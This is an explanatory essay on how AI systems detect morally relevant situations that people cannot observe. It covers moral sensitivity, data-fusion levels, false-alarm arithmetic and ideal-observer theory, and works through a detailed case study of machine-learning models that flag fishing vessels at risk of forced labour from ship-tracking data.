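# How AI Systems Detect Morally Relevant Situations That People Cannot Observe

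## From a sensor signal to a moral judgement

Researchers, companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, ship positions, brain recordings, camera footage and private messages for signs of mass killing, forced labour, hidden awareness in a patient or planned violence. People could not detect these morally important situations unaided, because the signal lies outside human senses, comes from too many places at once, or only shows up when someone compares millions of records.

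A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that counts for or against some action, such as that a person is in pain or has not consented. Software can record everything a camera can and still miss such a fact. It can also apply a sound principle to a scene it has misread. For example, a system that stops knife attacks will do harm if it mistakes surgery for an attack and stops the surgeon. How far people should rely on such a system therefore depends a good deal on where its errors occur between the sensor signal and the moral judgement.

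### Noticing, judging and acting

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character. He defined sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the responses open to one. A person then uses judgement to choose the most justified response, and motivation and character determine whether they carry it out. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews attempts to measure sensitivity. For a machine that watches and may never act itself, the most useful part of Rest's idea is the ability to notice which features of a situation are morally relevant, and in what way.

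Jordan opens with a case in which the decision-maker had all the facts, so better evidence would not have helped him. The fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s, ruptured when another car struck it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at Ford reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake when he started the job, but that it had faded into something "removed" and "dispassionate".

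There is some evidence that noticing and judging are separate abilities. Dental students took a test of ethical sensitivity, in which they had to pick out the ethical issues in a conversation with a patient, and a test of moral judgement. The two scores had a correlation of 0.51 among first-year students and 0.24 among third-year students, and the latter was not statistically significant. Jordan also describes a study in which television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident. On average, they mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the reporting and fewer than 2 of the 6 parties it affected. Rest and his colleagues did not think the four components run in a fixed order, and a judgement about what is at stake can lead someone to re-examine the situation.

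Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Lawrence Blum criticises moral philosophy for concentrating on rules and choices and neglecting how people come to see a situation as a moral one. An agent may deliberate well and test her principles strictly, he writes, but this "may be for naught" if she misperceives the situation. *Mistakes We Make* calls this perceptual failure. The agent takes a situation to be morally neutral, so she never starts to reason about it and does wrong unintentionally.

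Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, draws a finer distinction between seeing a wrong act and seeing its wrongness. A dog can see a stabbing, which is wrong, but it does not follow that the dog sees the wrongness. In his other example, A receives change for a hundred-dollar bill and a moment later lies to B, who needs a small loan, by saying that he has no more cash. A bystander who heard only the lie would have no reason to suspect anything was wrong. A bystander who also saw A receive the change has the facts, but may still not recognize that A has wronged B.

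People seem much more likely to notice an ethical issue when it is conspicuous. Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, gave 21 doctoral students an interactive story about a drone team at an earthquake site. Twenty saw an ethical problem when the team looked for real rescue missions to show off drones that still had battery and usability faults. Only five students made choices that led to a scene in which the team had left its spare generators behind and thought of borrowing one from the firefighters. Two of the five saw a problem. These numbers are tiny, and the students had the advantage of reading a description of the situation, which a system working from sensor signals doesn't have.

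### The five steps

Suppose a camera in a large building records a person lying still on the floor while someone else kneels over him with a blade against the side of his chest. An AI system must take five steps to get from the light reaching the lens to a decision to intervene.

| Step | What it yields in the example | JDL level |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Brightness values, edges, movement | 0 |
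| Object | Two people and a blade | 1 |
| Situation | One person presses the blade to the other, who does not move | 2 |
| Moral description | "Assault", "surgery" or "play" | none |
| Principle | "Stop people from injuring others against their will" | none |

The right-hand column refers to the standard model of data fusion, which is the combining of data from several sensors or records into one estimate of what is happening. A subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee on defence research, developed the model in the late 1980s to organise military work on the subject. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who helped to create and revise the model, claim little authority for it ("We made it up"), but engineers still use its levels widely.

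The levels differ in what a system estimates. Level 0 covers signals and features, while Level 1 covers what an individual entity is, where it is and how it moves. Level 2, situation assessment, covers the relations between entities. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, includes intent among the examples of Level 2, and Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* adds the understanding of scenes. Much of what separates surgery from assault is therefore already part of the situation. Whether the kneeling person is a doctor, whether the other man agreed and whether the blade is a rubber prop in a rehearsal are questions of fact that more data may settle.

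Steinberg and colleagues warn against reading the numbered levels as steps that must be taken in order. Information also passes from higher levels to lower ones. For example, recognising an operating theatre makes it more likely that the blade is a scalpel. Machine learning can also skip levels and go straight from measurements to a situation, as when a network labels a clip "violent" directly from the pixels. When such a network errs, its developers cannot easily tell whether it misidentified the object, the relation between the people or the sort of occasion.

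Level 3, which is above these, estimates impacts, by which Llinas and colleagues mean consequences for "one's own assets and goals". A Level 3 assessment takes somebody's goals as given and works out what threatens them. A burglar's lookout, for example, could make a Level 3 assessment of the police. This is not enough for a moral description, which has to include the interests of people whose goals the system's owner may not share.

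Steinberg and colleagues allow an "entity" to be any aspect of the subject under discussion, at any degree of abstraction, so their formalism allows a moral description to be estimated like any other state. Such an estimate is difficult to test. Engineers test a detector against ground truth, an independent record of the facts. Someone can inspect an object to confirm that it was a knife, but the usual check for "assault" is to ask people what they would call the event, which measures agreement with those people. This hardly matters in clear cases, where almost everyone gives the same answer, but in disputed cases the detector's score depends on whom the developers asked.

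An error at the fourth step can also cause harm even when someone follows the principle correctly, so rewriting the principle would not fix the error. If the man on the floor has a collapsed lung and a doctor is cutting between his ribs to let out the trapped air, a guard who pulls the doctor away is still following the principle in the last row of the table.

### What machines can observe

Machines exceed human observation in three ways, and each helps at a different point in this sequence.

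Some sensors register signals that human senses do not pick up. An infrared camera shows a warm body in the dark, a radar satellite forms images through cloud, and electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity that a doctor at the bedside cannot see. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has based part of his case for military robots on such sensors. They extend what can be measured, but the measurements are often hard to interpret because the sensor records a proxy for what the operator wants to know. If heat is the proxy for a living person, a recently parked engine can be mistaken for one unless other evidence rules it out.

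A program can check far more material than people can, such as every frame from ten thousand cameras or every satellite pass over a province, without lapses in attention. Even if none of its individual observations is better than a person's, it finds things because it examines images that nobody would otherwise look at. It also produces false alarms across all the material it checks.

Linking is the most powerful of the three and the hardest to check by eye. Audi's lie is a small example, since neither the change for the hundred-dollar bill nor the remark to B means anything on its own. A system that joins travel, payment and employment records works at the level of the situation, because it can infer relations that no single record contains. But if it merges the records of two people with the same name, it can infer a relation that does not exist.

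Linking raises a moral question about the watching itself. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, holds that a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the nurse to know, but she does not expect her employer to know. The theory fits well with one of the scenes that Battistuzzi and colleagues put to their students, in which drones film an earthquake site at the request of the officer in charge, and casualties may appear in the pictures. One student answered that nobody should share the images outside the rescue effort. Another imagined a video on social media renewing people's distress a year later. Both objected to where the footage might go, but not to filming for the rescue. On this view, linking records in a database can breach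 privacy even if every record already existed somewhere.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Most of these harms are rare among everything a system observes, and their rarity alone can make a good detector unreliable. Suppose a sensor monitors a million scenes and the harm is present in 1 of every 10,000, a fraction called the base rate. The sensor has 99% recall, meaning it finds 99% of the real cases, and a 1% false positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless scenes.

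Of the million scenes, 100 contain the harm, and the sensor flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it flags 9,999 of those. It has raised 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real cases, is 99/10,098, or just under 1%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision improves if we add a second sensor with the same recall and false positive rate and count only the scenes that both flag. If their errors are independent, the second sensor flags 98 of the 99 real cases but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so precision rises to 98/198, or about 50%. A third independent sensor would raise it to about 99%, while combined recall would fall only to 97%.

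How much the second sensor improves precision depends on how independent its errors are from the first one's. If it makes the same errors, it flags the same 99 real cases and the same 9,999 harmless ones, so precision does not change, though operators may become more confident in the alerts. If it still catches 99% of the real cases but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, precision is 1.9%. If it repeats only a tenth of them, precision is still below 9%.

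Sensors and programs can easily share errors. Two cameras may be misled by the same shadow, and two programs may have learned from the same badly labelled pictures. In the JDL scheme, checking for shared errors falls under Level 4, where a system assesses itself, including the alignment of its sensors and the accuracy of its models. This check deserves at least as much attention as the reported accuracy of either sensor.

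When should anyone act on an alarm? Write p for the probability that the harm is real, c_F for the cost of a false alarm (acting when nothing is wrong) and c_M for the cost of a miss (doing nothing when the harm is real). Let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_M. Acting is the better choice when

p × c_M > (1 − p) × c_F, which rearranges to p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

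The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A single alarm from the first sensor gives a probability of 1%, far below the threshold, but two independent alarms raise it to about 50%, which is well above. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9, the totals over the million scenes are as follows.

| Policy | Wrong interventions | Misses | Total cost |
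|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Act on one sensor's alarm | 9,999 | 1 | 10,008 |
| Act when two independent sensors agree | about 100 | about 2 | about 118 |

Acting on a single sensor with 99% recall is about eleven times worse than having no system. It is justified only if one considers a miss more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. People do judge some harms this way, and in those cases a single alarm is enough reason to act.

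The formula also shows why it is usually better to send someone to look first. An unnecessary visit by a nurse or an inspector does much less harm than a wrongful arrest. If it does a twentieth of the harm, and failing to look is as bad as any other miss, the threshold for a visit drops to about 0.55%, and the lone alarm, at 1%, is above it. This only works where somebody can go and look, which limits its use for systems meant to detect what people cannot observe.

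The formula cannot supply c_F and c_M, which must be on the same scale. It also doesn't account for who is harmed by the errors. The 9,999 people a single sensor wrongly flags may well be different people from the 99 it helps, and may all come from one neighbourhood.

### When another sensor cannot help

An alarm is evidence of harm because harm makes an alarm more likely. With the first sensor, an alarm is 99 times as likely in a harmful scene as in a harmless one, so the odds of harm are 99 times as high after an alarm as before it. If an alarm were equally likely in both scenes, it would not change the odds.

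In a hypothetical case, two nurses hold a woman with advanced dementia still while a doctor injects a sedative. She has said no. Her daughter has signed the consent form, and the doctor has found that she lacks the capacity to decide. The drug eases her distress within the hour. Two observers agree on all of this, on the force the nurses used and on what each person intended, yet one calls it care and the other assault. They disagree about how much a refusal counts from someone in her condition.

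The two observers' descriptions do not differ in anything a sensor could detect, so a heart monitor, a second camera or a recording of the nurses' conversation would give the same reading whichever observer is right. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1, and adding more instruments would not change the probability. Only an argument about refusals, or perhaps a comparison with other cases, could change either observer's mind.

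People can easily conclude too early that a dispute is about ethics rather than facts. If the doctor had never assessed the patient's capacity, or the daughter had signed under pressure from the ward, more records would matter, and people who thought they disagreed about ethics might find that they had disagreed about what happened. So it makes sense to keep collecting facts while they are still in doubt. But when both observers have read all the data and agree about it, there is no reason to expect another sensor to settle their dispute.

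### Would a better observer be a better judge?

One tradition in philosophy gives fuller perception a central place in moral judgement. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list his six requirements: the observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can picture and use all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. As Kawall explains, some versions of the theory hold that acts are right because the ideal observer would favour them, so there is no prior rightness for the observer to detect.

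No human being meets the description. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer, and they propose an artificial moral advisor that gathers facts from the surroundings and recommends what best fits the user's own moral criteria. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin end up, and a shopper who cares about hens may choose eggs by how friendly the packaging looks. In a graver example, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which killed more people, did not. The advisor could have alerted health officials that they were treating similar cases differently. In all of these examples, people already hold the relevant principle but lack attention or information, so the case for using a machine looks strong.

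The artificial moral advisor is weaker on moral sensitivity. Firth made his observer know every non-ethical fact because limiting it to "every relevant fact" would have required a test of moral relevance, and that would have assumed an answer to the question he was asking. A working machine cannot take in everything, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user say what counts. The advice then has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A user who has never thought about how hens live will get no warning about eggs. The advisor might ask the user questions and offer a menu of values, as they suggest, but then whoever wrote the menu has already picked out some of what is morally relevant.

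*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes more recent proposals in which the advisor itself identifies moral dilemmas by classifying ethical challenges. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) rejects the idea of AI as an oracle with the right answers because, as far as anyone knows, moral improvement comes from people arguing with one another. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports a related criticism, that such advisors treat moral principles as stable although moral values shift with context. Both objections concern how the facts are used after they are gathered, not how they are gathered.

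McDowell (1979) poses the deeper challenge in *Virtue and Reason*. He too thinks of moral knowledge as something like perception. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. But this sensitivity does not consist of deducing what to do from a rule as the major premise ("do not hurt people's feelings") and the facts as the minor premise. McDowell thinks no adult moral outlook can be codified in this way. However carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases.

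His own example, kindness, shows why. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, and it is irrelevant that another will be upset. So a kind person must also notice rights and, by the same reasoning, whatever else might matter in the case. One therefore cannot build separate detectors for kindness and fairness and add up their results.

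McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs everything up. When courage calls for staying, the danger to her own life is, in his word, "silenced", meaning that it gives her no reason to leave. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold formula, in which every consideration has to enter as part of c_F or c_M. Some people would say that reading a stranger's medical file is forbidden and should not be weighed against a possible rescue. An engineer can represent this by making c_F enormous, but somebody must already have made the moral decision by other means.

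Joris Graff, a philosopher who draws on McDowell and others, applies this line of thought to machines. He argues that nobody can codify moral sensitivity or fully instil it through training, though he allows that machines may manage in limited domains. His claim about codifying is persuasive against systems that run on hand-written moral rules, but his claim about training needs more support, since a learning system does not require anyone to write the rules down. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) use the same Aristotelian tradition to argue for machine learning. Because Aristotle held that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular cases, they propose that a machine acquire its dispositions from people's reactions, from review of its own past choices and from the example of people who behave well. Language models, which learn mostly from examples, already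 give moral assessments that respond to context in open-ended conversation, and researchers have begun to test whether vision models pick out what matters in a household scene.

McDowell takes from Wittgenstein an argument about rules that casts doubt on whether training can produce moral sensitivity. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008. His earlier work did not rule this out, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one way of continuing. Likewise, a classifier that has matched human verdicts on every scene in its test set could still depart from them on new scenes. The same problem arises for human pupils, who are McDowell's actual subject. Wittgenstein's reply in the human case was that people share a form of life, a background of needs and reactions that leads most of them to continue in the same way.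 A machine trained on what people write has some of the products of that background but not the background itself, and whether that is enough remains an open question. The argument gives good reason to distrust a test score as proof of general moral sensitivity, but it does not establish that a machine could never have it.

It also explains why limited domains are more promising. In a hospital's operating theatres, the range of situations is narrow, staff agree on nearly all the descriptions, and records show who was due for which operation. Engineers can therefore obtain meaningful measurements of recall and precision there. But those measurements apply only inside the domain, and the pixels alone don't show when a situation falls outside it. For example, a detector that has learned to classify every incision in an operating theatre as surgery will also classify a stabbing there as surgery.

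## Finding forced labour at sea from ship-tracking data

A fishing vessel can stay at sea for months, and nobody on land can see how its crew are living. People can often track where it goes, though, because many ships carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position by radio. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* explains that AIS began as a tool for avoiding collisions. Satellites also pick up the signals, so researchers can follow fishing fleets around the world.

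In *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor* (2021), McDonald, Costello and colleagues searched ship-tracking data for vessels whose crews might be working under duress. The data came from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that maps human activity at sea. The study covered 16,261 industrial fishing vessels between 2012 and 2018, including longliners, which trail long lines of baited hooks, trawlers, which drag nets, and squid jiggers, which catch squid on lures at night.

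### What a ship's track can show

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defines forced labour as work that a person did not volunteer for and does under threat of a penalty. It lists 11 indicators: deception, isolation, restricted movement, excessive overtime, abusive conditions, violence, threats, debt bondage, unpaid wages, confiscated identity papers and exploitation of a worker's vulnerability. Satellites can at best detect proxies for a few of these.

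To choose the proxies, McDonald and colleagues read investigative journalism and asked experts from campaigning organisations what they would look for in a ship's movements. They chose 27 features for each ship in each year. Some come directly from the AIS signals, some come from software that infers when a ship is fishing, and others, such as engine power, describe the ship itself. Most of the suspicious features also have an ordinary explanation.

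| Feature | Possible sign of | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long distance from port | Isolation | The fish are far from land |
| Many fishing hours a day | Excessive overtime | The crew work in shifts |
| Few, long voyages | Isolation, restricted movement, avoidance of inspectors | Other ships bring food and fuel |
| Gaps in AIS transmission | Concealment | Poor reception |
| Meetings with other ships | Transfer of crew or catch away from port officials | Routine deliveries |

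There is also an economic reason to expect ships that use forced labour to move differently. emLab's *Shining a light on forced labor at sea* points out that forced labour lowers the cost of fishing, and the owner can spend the savings on fuel to go further out. But a ship that is cheap to run for some other reason might produce a similar track.

A ship's track does not show unpaid wages, a confiscated passport or a debt to a recruiter. The model was trained on cases in which the most common indicators of forced labour were abusive conditions, restricted movement and isolation. Only one of the ships in those cases had a report of debt bondage, so the model may be poor at finding crews who are kept aboard by debt rather than confinement.

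Several of the features are themselves estimates. A neural network classifies whether a longliner or trawler is fishing at each recorded position. For squid jiggers, the software instead uses a fixed rule that counts the ship as fishing if it is more than 10 nautical miles from shore and moves at less than 1.5 knots for over four hours at night. Ship registries supplied the crew size for only 16% of the records, and another neural network estimated the rest. Errors in identifying an object or an activity carry over into the description of the situation.

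Whether the work is morally wrong in the way forced labour is then depends on consent, which none of the features measure. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that crew sometimes choose to work in poor conditions, so the ILO indicators do not guarantee that the work is involuntary. Two ships could follow the same course for a year even if one crew signed up for high pay and the other cannot leave. Unlike the dispute over the sedated patient, this is a question of fact that more evidence could settle, but that evidence has to come from the crew.

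### Learning without confirmed negatives

Programmers usually train a classifier on both positive and negative examples, which here would be ships with forced labour and ships without it. McDonald and colleagues could find reports of ships with forced labour, but human rights experts told them that no certificate could reliably guarantee that a ship was free of it. The team therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which uses known positive cases and a large group of cases whose status is unknown. Their procedure had five steps.

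1. They collected 193 reported cases on named fishing or cargo ships, each with at least one ILO indicator and some support such as an eyewitness or an investigation. Because few reports said when the abuse took place, they labelled the year before the report as positive. After matching the reports to usable AIS records, they had 22 positive "vessel-years" (21 by another count in the same paper) and 66,314 unlabelled ones.
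2. They drew a random sample of unlabelled vessel-years, as many as there were positives, and trained a random forest to tell the two groups apart. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, in this case 1,000, whose results the program combines.
3. They repeated this with 100 different samples and averaged the scores. If a fifth of the unlabelled ships are really offenders, each sample wrongly treats about four of them as innocent, but they are different ships each time, so no single wrong label has much influence.
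4. They tested the method by splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine and checking the tenth. They kept all cases from one ship or one news source in the same part, since a model that had learned from one ship in a report might find its sister ship too easily.
5. They chose the score above which a ship would count as "high-risk". The best cutoff was the one with the highest value of recall² divided by the share of all vessel-years flagged.

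The researchers can estimate recall from such data because recall depends only on ships that did use forced labour. They hold back some known cases, run the model and count how many of those cases it flags, leaving the unlabelled ships out of the count. The result applies to offenders in general only if the reported cases resemble the unreported ones, which is doubtful when journalists and campaigners watch some fleets more closely than others.

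Precision concerns the flagged ships, and nobody has checked most of those. A flag on an unlabelled ship could be a discovery or a mistake, and the data look the same either way. By the formula in the previous section, precision equals recall times the base rate, divided by the share flagged. In testing, average recall was 92% and the model flagged 20% of vessel-years. The base rate is unknown, so precision could be almost anything:

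| If forced labour is present in | Precision would be | False positive rate would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of vessel-years | 4.6% | 19% |
| 5% | 23% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 12% |
| 20% | 92% | 2% |

Every row fits the test results equally well, so the precision remains unknown. The measure in step 5 can still be used to choose a cutoff. It is recall² divided by the share flagged, which equals recall times precision divided by the base rate. Because the base rate is the same at every cutoff, the cutoff that maximises the measure also maximises recall times precision.

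### How many ships the model flagged

The model rated between 2,300 and 4,200 ships as high-risk in at least one year, or 14–26% of the total. Based on estimated crew sizes, between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on these ships. This figure includes everyone aboard, so it is a count of potential victims. The features that best distinguished high-risk ships from the others were engine power, maximum distance from port, voyages per year and daily fishing hours.

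McDonald and colleagues also report that the model recovered 92–100% of the known positives. This range comes from final models fitted to all the data, including those same positives, so the 92% from the ten-part test is the fairer figure. It is based on about two dozen ships. The ranges come from varying how many years before a report counted as positive, and they don't include the uncertainty from having so few cases.

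The model flagged 45–94% of squid jiggers and 33–60% of longliners as high-risk, but only 1–4% of trawlers. High-risk ships visited ports in 79 countries in 2018, and no known offender had visited ports in 64 of those countries during the study period. The model may have found places that journalists had overlooked, or it may have been raising false alarms there.

Only 58 of the 193 ships documented as offenders used AIS and transmitted often enough to follow, so most never entered the analysis. These 58 appear to include 35 refrigerated cargo ships. The model used whether a fishing vessel had met one of these cargo ships as a clue, but did not classify the cargo ships themselves. Some reports gave only a ship's name, and the researchers discarded matches on common names such as Lucky Star because they could easily have picked the wrong vessel.

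### The objections of Swartz and colleagues

In a letter to the same journal, *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a “proof of concept”*, Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues (2021) objected to the model's limited data, its assumptions and its validation. They worried that it would misinform policy on a serious human rights violation.

McDonald, Costello and colleagues replied in *Challenges and opportunities for identifying forced labor using satellite-based fishing vessel monitoring* that AIS covers the ships they were studying fairly well, since about 52–85% of large fishing vessels carry it, and about 80% of those on the high seas. They had spent more than a year collecting public reports and had looked for a list of ships free of forced labour but found none. They said the ten-part test was a suitable validation technique for small datasets. They also said that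 "high risk" meant only a score above the cutoff, and that no one can infer a probability from it.

The reply deals well with the suspicion that the model had merely memorised its examples. But the held-back reports used for testing have the same selection bias as the training reports, because both include only cases that became public. A test on known positives also can't measure false alarms. McDonald and colleagues say that their cutoff "theoretically" minimises both kinds of error, giving them equal weight. Inspectors, customs officers and newspaper editors should not treat the two as equally serious.

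They also stressed that they were predicting forced labour, not explaining it. This is a fair defence of using features such as engine power, which nobody thinks causes abuse. But it means a captain who shortened his voyages might lower his score without treating the crew any better.

### A second model and a check on certified ships

Two years later, Joo, McDonald and colleagues at Global Fishing Watch revisited the problem in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (2023). They criticised the first model for having few positives, no check on innocent ships, a biased cutoff and no fairness tests. They collected 358 reported cases in 11 languages, of which 72 matched AIS records for the right year, and compared them with 107,256 unlabelled vessel-years. They also added purse seiners, ships that encircle fish with a net.

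Their treatment of the unknown base rate is more careful. They describe the unlabelled ships as a mixture of offenders and others:

f_unlabelled(x) = α × f_positive(x) + (1 − α) × f_negative(x)

Here x is a pattern of features, each f describes how common that pattern is in a group of ships, and α is the share of offenders among the unlabelled ships. Researchers can estimate f_unlabelled and f_positive from their data, but not f_negative. They therefore cannot work out α, because a ship that behaves like an offender may be innocent.

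They can, however, find a ceiling for α. Suppose half of the reported offenders score above some level, while only 14% of the unlabelled ships do. Even if all of those high-scoring ships were offenders, offenders could make up at most 0.14/0.5, or 28%, of the unlabelled ships. Joo and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole range of scores and also got 28%. They then set the cutoff so the model flagged about that share. The ceiling is valid only if the reported cases are typical, and it doesn't cover ships that cannot be tracked.

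The model flags as many ships as the data allow, and the researchers accept that it probably flags too many. They think the extra flags do little harm if officials use the results to guide inspections and never as evidence in court.

Overall recall was 89%. The results for each type of ship are less reassuring.

| Type of ship | Share of all vessel-years flagged | Reported cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
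| Squid jiggers | 93% | 14 of 14 |
| Longliners | 79% | 40 of 40 |
| Purse seiners | 63% | 5 of 7 |
| Trawlers | 6% | 5 of 11 |

The model's perfect recall on squid jiggers means little because it flagged 93% of them, and flagging every one would have achieved the same recall. The figures are equally consistent with nearly all of these ships using forced labour and with the model having learned to recognise squid fishing instead. A label that applies to nearly all squid jiggers also gives an inspector little help in choosing which one to inspect. The label is more useful for trawlers, because the model flagged reported cases about eight times as often as trawlers in general, but it missed more than half of those cases.

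Joo and colleagues also obtained confidential records of 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified as meeting the ILO's standards for work in fishing. The model classified 98% of them as negative. This was the first test of either model on ships with some evidence of decent conditions, but it was an easy one, because the model classified 94% of all trawlers as negative. The sample included no longliners, squid jiggers or ships under Asian flags, so the false positive rate remains unknown for the ships that the model most often classifies as positive. A certificate based on one visit in port also can't guarantee good treatment at sea.

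The fairness test has a similar gap. The model could treat Asian ships unfairly by raising more false alarms for innocent ones, but nobody could measure that without certified ships from Asia. The test did compare recall, which was 88% for reported ships under Asian flags and 92% for others, so there is no sign that the model is better at catching Asian offenders.

In an undated Global Fishing Watch interview, *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, Joo says a newer version of the model classified more than 90% of the certified ships as negative and more than 90% of the reported ships as positive. She adds that it works only for patterns similar to those in its training data.

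Interviews with workers give a rough idea of the base rate without relying on the models. According to The Maritime Executive's *Study: Forced Labor Persists Aboard Fishing Vessels* (2026), a large ILO survey in Southeast Asia estimated that 20% of migrant fishers were in forced labour, with more abuse on tuna vessels in distant waters. This figure can't be used in the precision table because the survey counted people rather than ships, and only migrants. But it suggests that forced labour in some fleets is far more common than the one-in-10,000 harm in the previous section. If so, false alarms are much less likely to far outnumber real cases.

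### Ships that do not broadcast

Both models can assess only ships that transmit their position. Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters* cites a 2024 Global Fishing Watch study that found about 75% of industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. Some crews switch off the transmitter to hide, but many ships are not required to carry one.

Radar can find these ships because it detects the hull itself, in darkness and through cloud. UNIAN's *Океани Землі переповнені "темними кораблями"*, a Ukrainian news report on "dark ships", describes how the researchers searched two petabytes of radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. They compared the ships in the images with 53 billion AIS positions to see which were broadcasting. Neural networks detected objects as small as 15 metres with over 97% accuracy, and distinguished fishing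 vessels from other vessels with 90% accuracy. In 2025 Global Fishing Watch added optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which roughly tripled its capacity to detect ships, according to its *In landmark year for ocean transparency*.

A radar image shows where a ship was when the satellite passed, but usually not which ship it was, when it left port or how many hours its crew fished that day. Radar is therefore very useful for estimating the size of the untracked fleet, but it cannot supply most of the 27 features for those ships. Joo and colleagues suggest combining AIS with radar, night-time light sensors and other sources, though this would need further research.

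Some newer work draws more information from the AIS data themselves. Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* describes 11 risk indicators for illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, which the organisation published in June 2026. The dataset separately counts gaps in a ship's signal that suggest the crew switched off the transmitter. It also records how often a ship met vessels reported for forced labour, and how many meetings separate it from such a vessel. These links could expose supply ships that keep an abusive operation going, but they could also cast suspicion on a tanker whose owner sells fuel to anyone. In September 2026 Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2, a Seattle research institute, to bring AI agents to ocean monitoring.

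### What have inspectors found?

The obvious way to test a flag is to board the ship and talk to the crew in private. Neither Global Fishing Watch nor any port authority appears to have published results from such checks, so neither model has a measured precision yet. Global Fishing Watch's *Forced Labor at Sea* describes a plan to give the model's outputs to port authorities and learn from what they find aboard. In her interview, Joo blames a "near-total absence" of labour inspections in fishing and says that port inspectors often lack the training to carry them out.

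Inspectors do use other products built on the same tracking data. Global Seafood Alliance's *Satellite- and AIS-powered Vessel Viewer aims to elevate fishing vessel transparency* describes a tool for checking a ship's identity and history. Port inspectors first tried it in four African countries, and Joo hopes the tool will one day include a section on labour. Global Fishing Watch says it helped bring about more than 400 actions against vessels in 2025, but these concerned illicit activity in general.

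Illegal fishing is much easier to establish from ship-tracking data than forced labour, as a case from Panama shows. Grist reports that in January 2025, tracking data and satellite analysis revealed 14 longliners operating in a protected area where fishing was prohibited. This helped the authorities build cases against several of them and led to the largest seizure for illegal fishing in the country's protected waters. A ship's track can provide much of the evidence for fishing in a closed area, because the offence depends on where the ship is and what it is doing, but evidence of forced labour would have to include what happened on deck.

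Officials could estimate the model's precision to within about 10 percentage points by inspecting 100 randomly chosen flagged ships, if the inspections were reliable. They would also have to board some unflagged ships to learn what the model misses. Joo and colleagues propose alternating between inspecting the ships most likely to be offenders and those that would provide new information for improving the model. Inspections can still miss forced labour because frightened fishers may say nothing, and McDonald and colleagues warn that the visits could put both crew and inspectors at risk.

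*Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Nakayama and colleagues, 2022) combines expert opinion with AIS records of more than 8.7 million fishing trips to rate the risk in ports and areas of sea. The ratings don't identify individual ships to inspect, but they could help a government decide where to send the few inspectors trained in labour law.

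### What a "high-risk" label justifies

Even a low probability of forced labour can justify an inspection. Suppose a needless inspection does a twentieth of the harm of leaving a crew in forced labour. By the threshold formula, officials should then inspect when the probability of forced labour is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the precision table, the probability for a flagged vessel is just below this threshold if forced labour is present in 1% of vessel-years, and well above it if the figure is 5%. Officials who can board only a few of the flagged ships should consider who has complained and what other records show when choosing among them. Joo suggests that a flag should lead to checks of contracts, health insurance and the number of crew shifts. These checks would also reveal many of the innocent explanations for a suspicious track.

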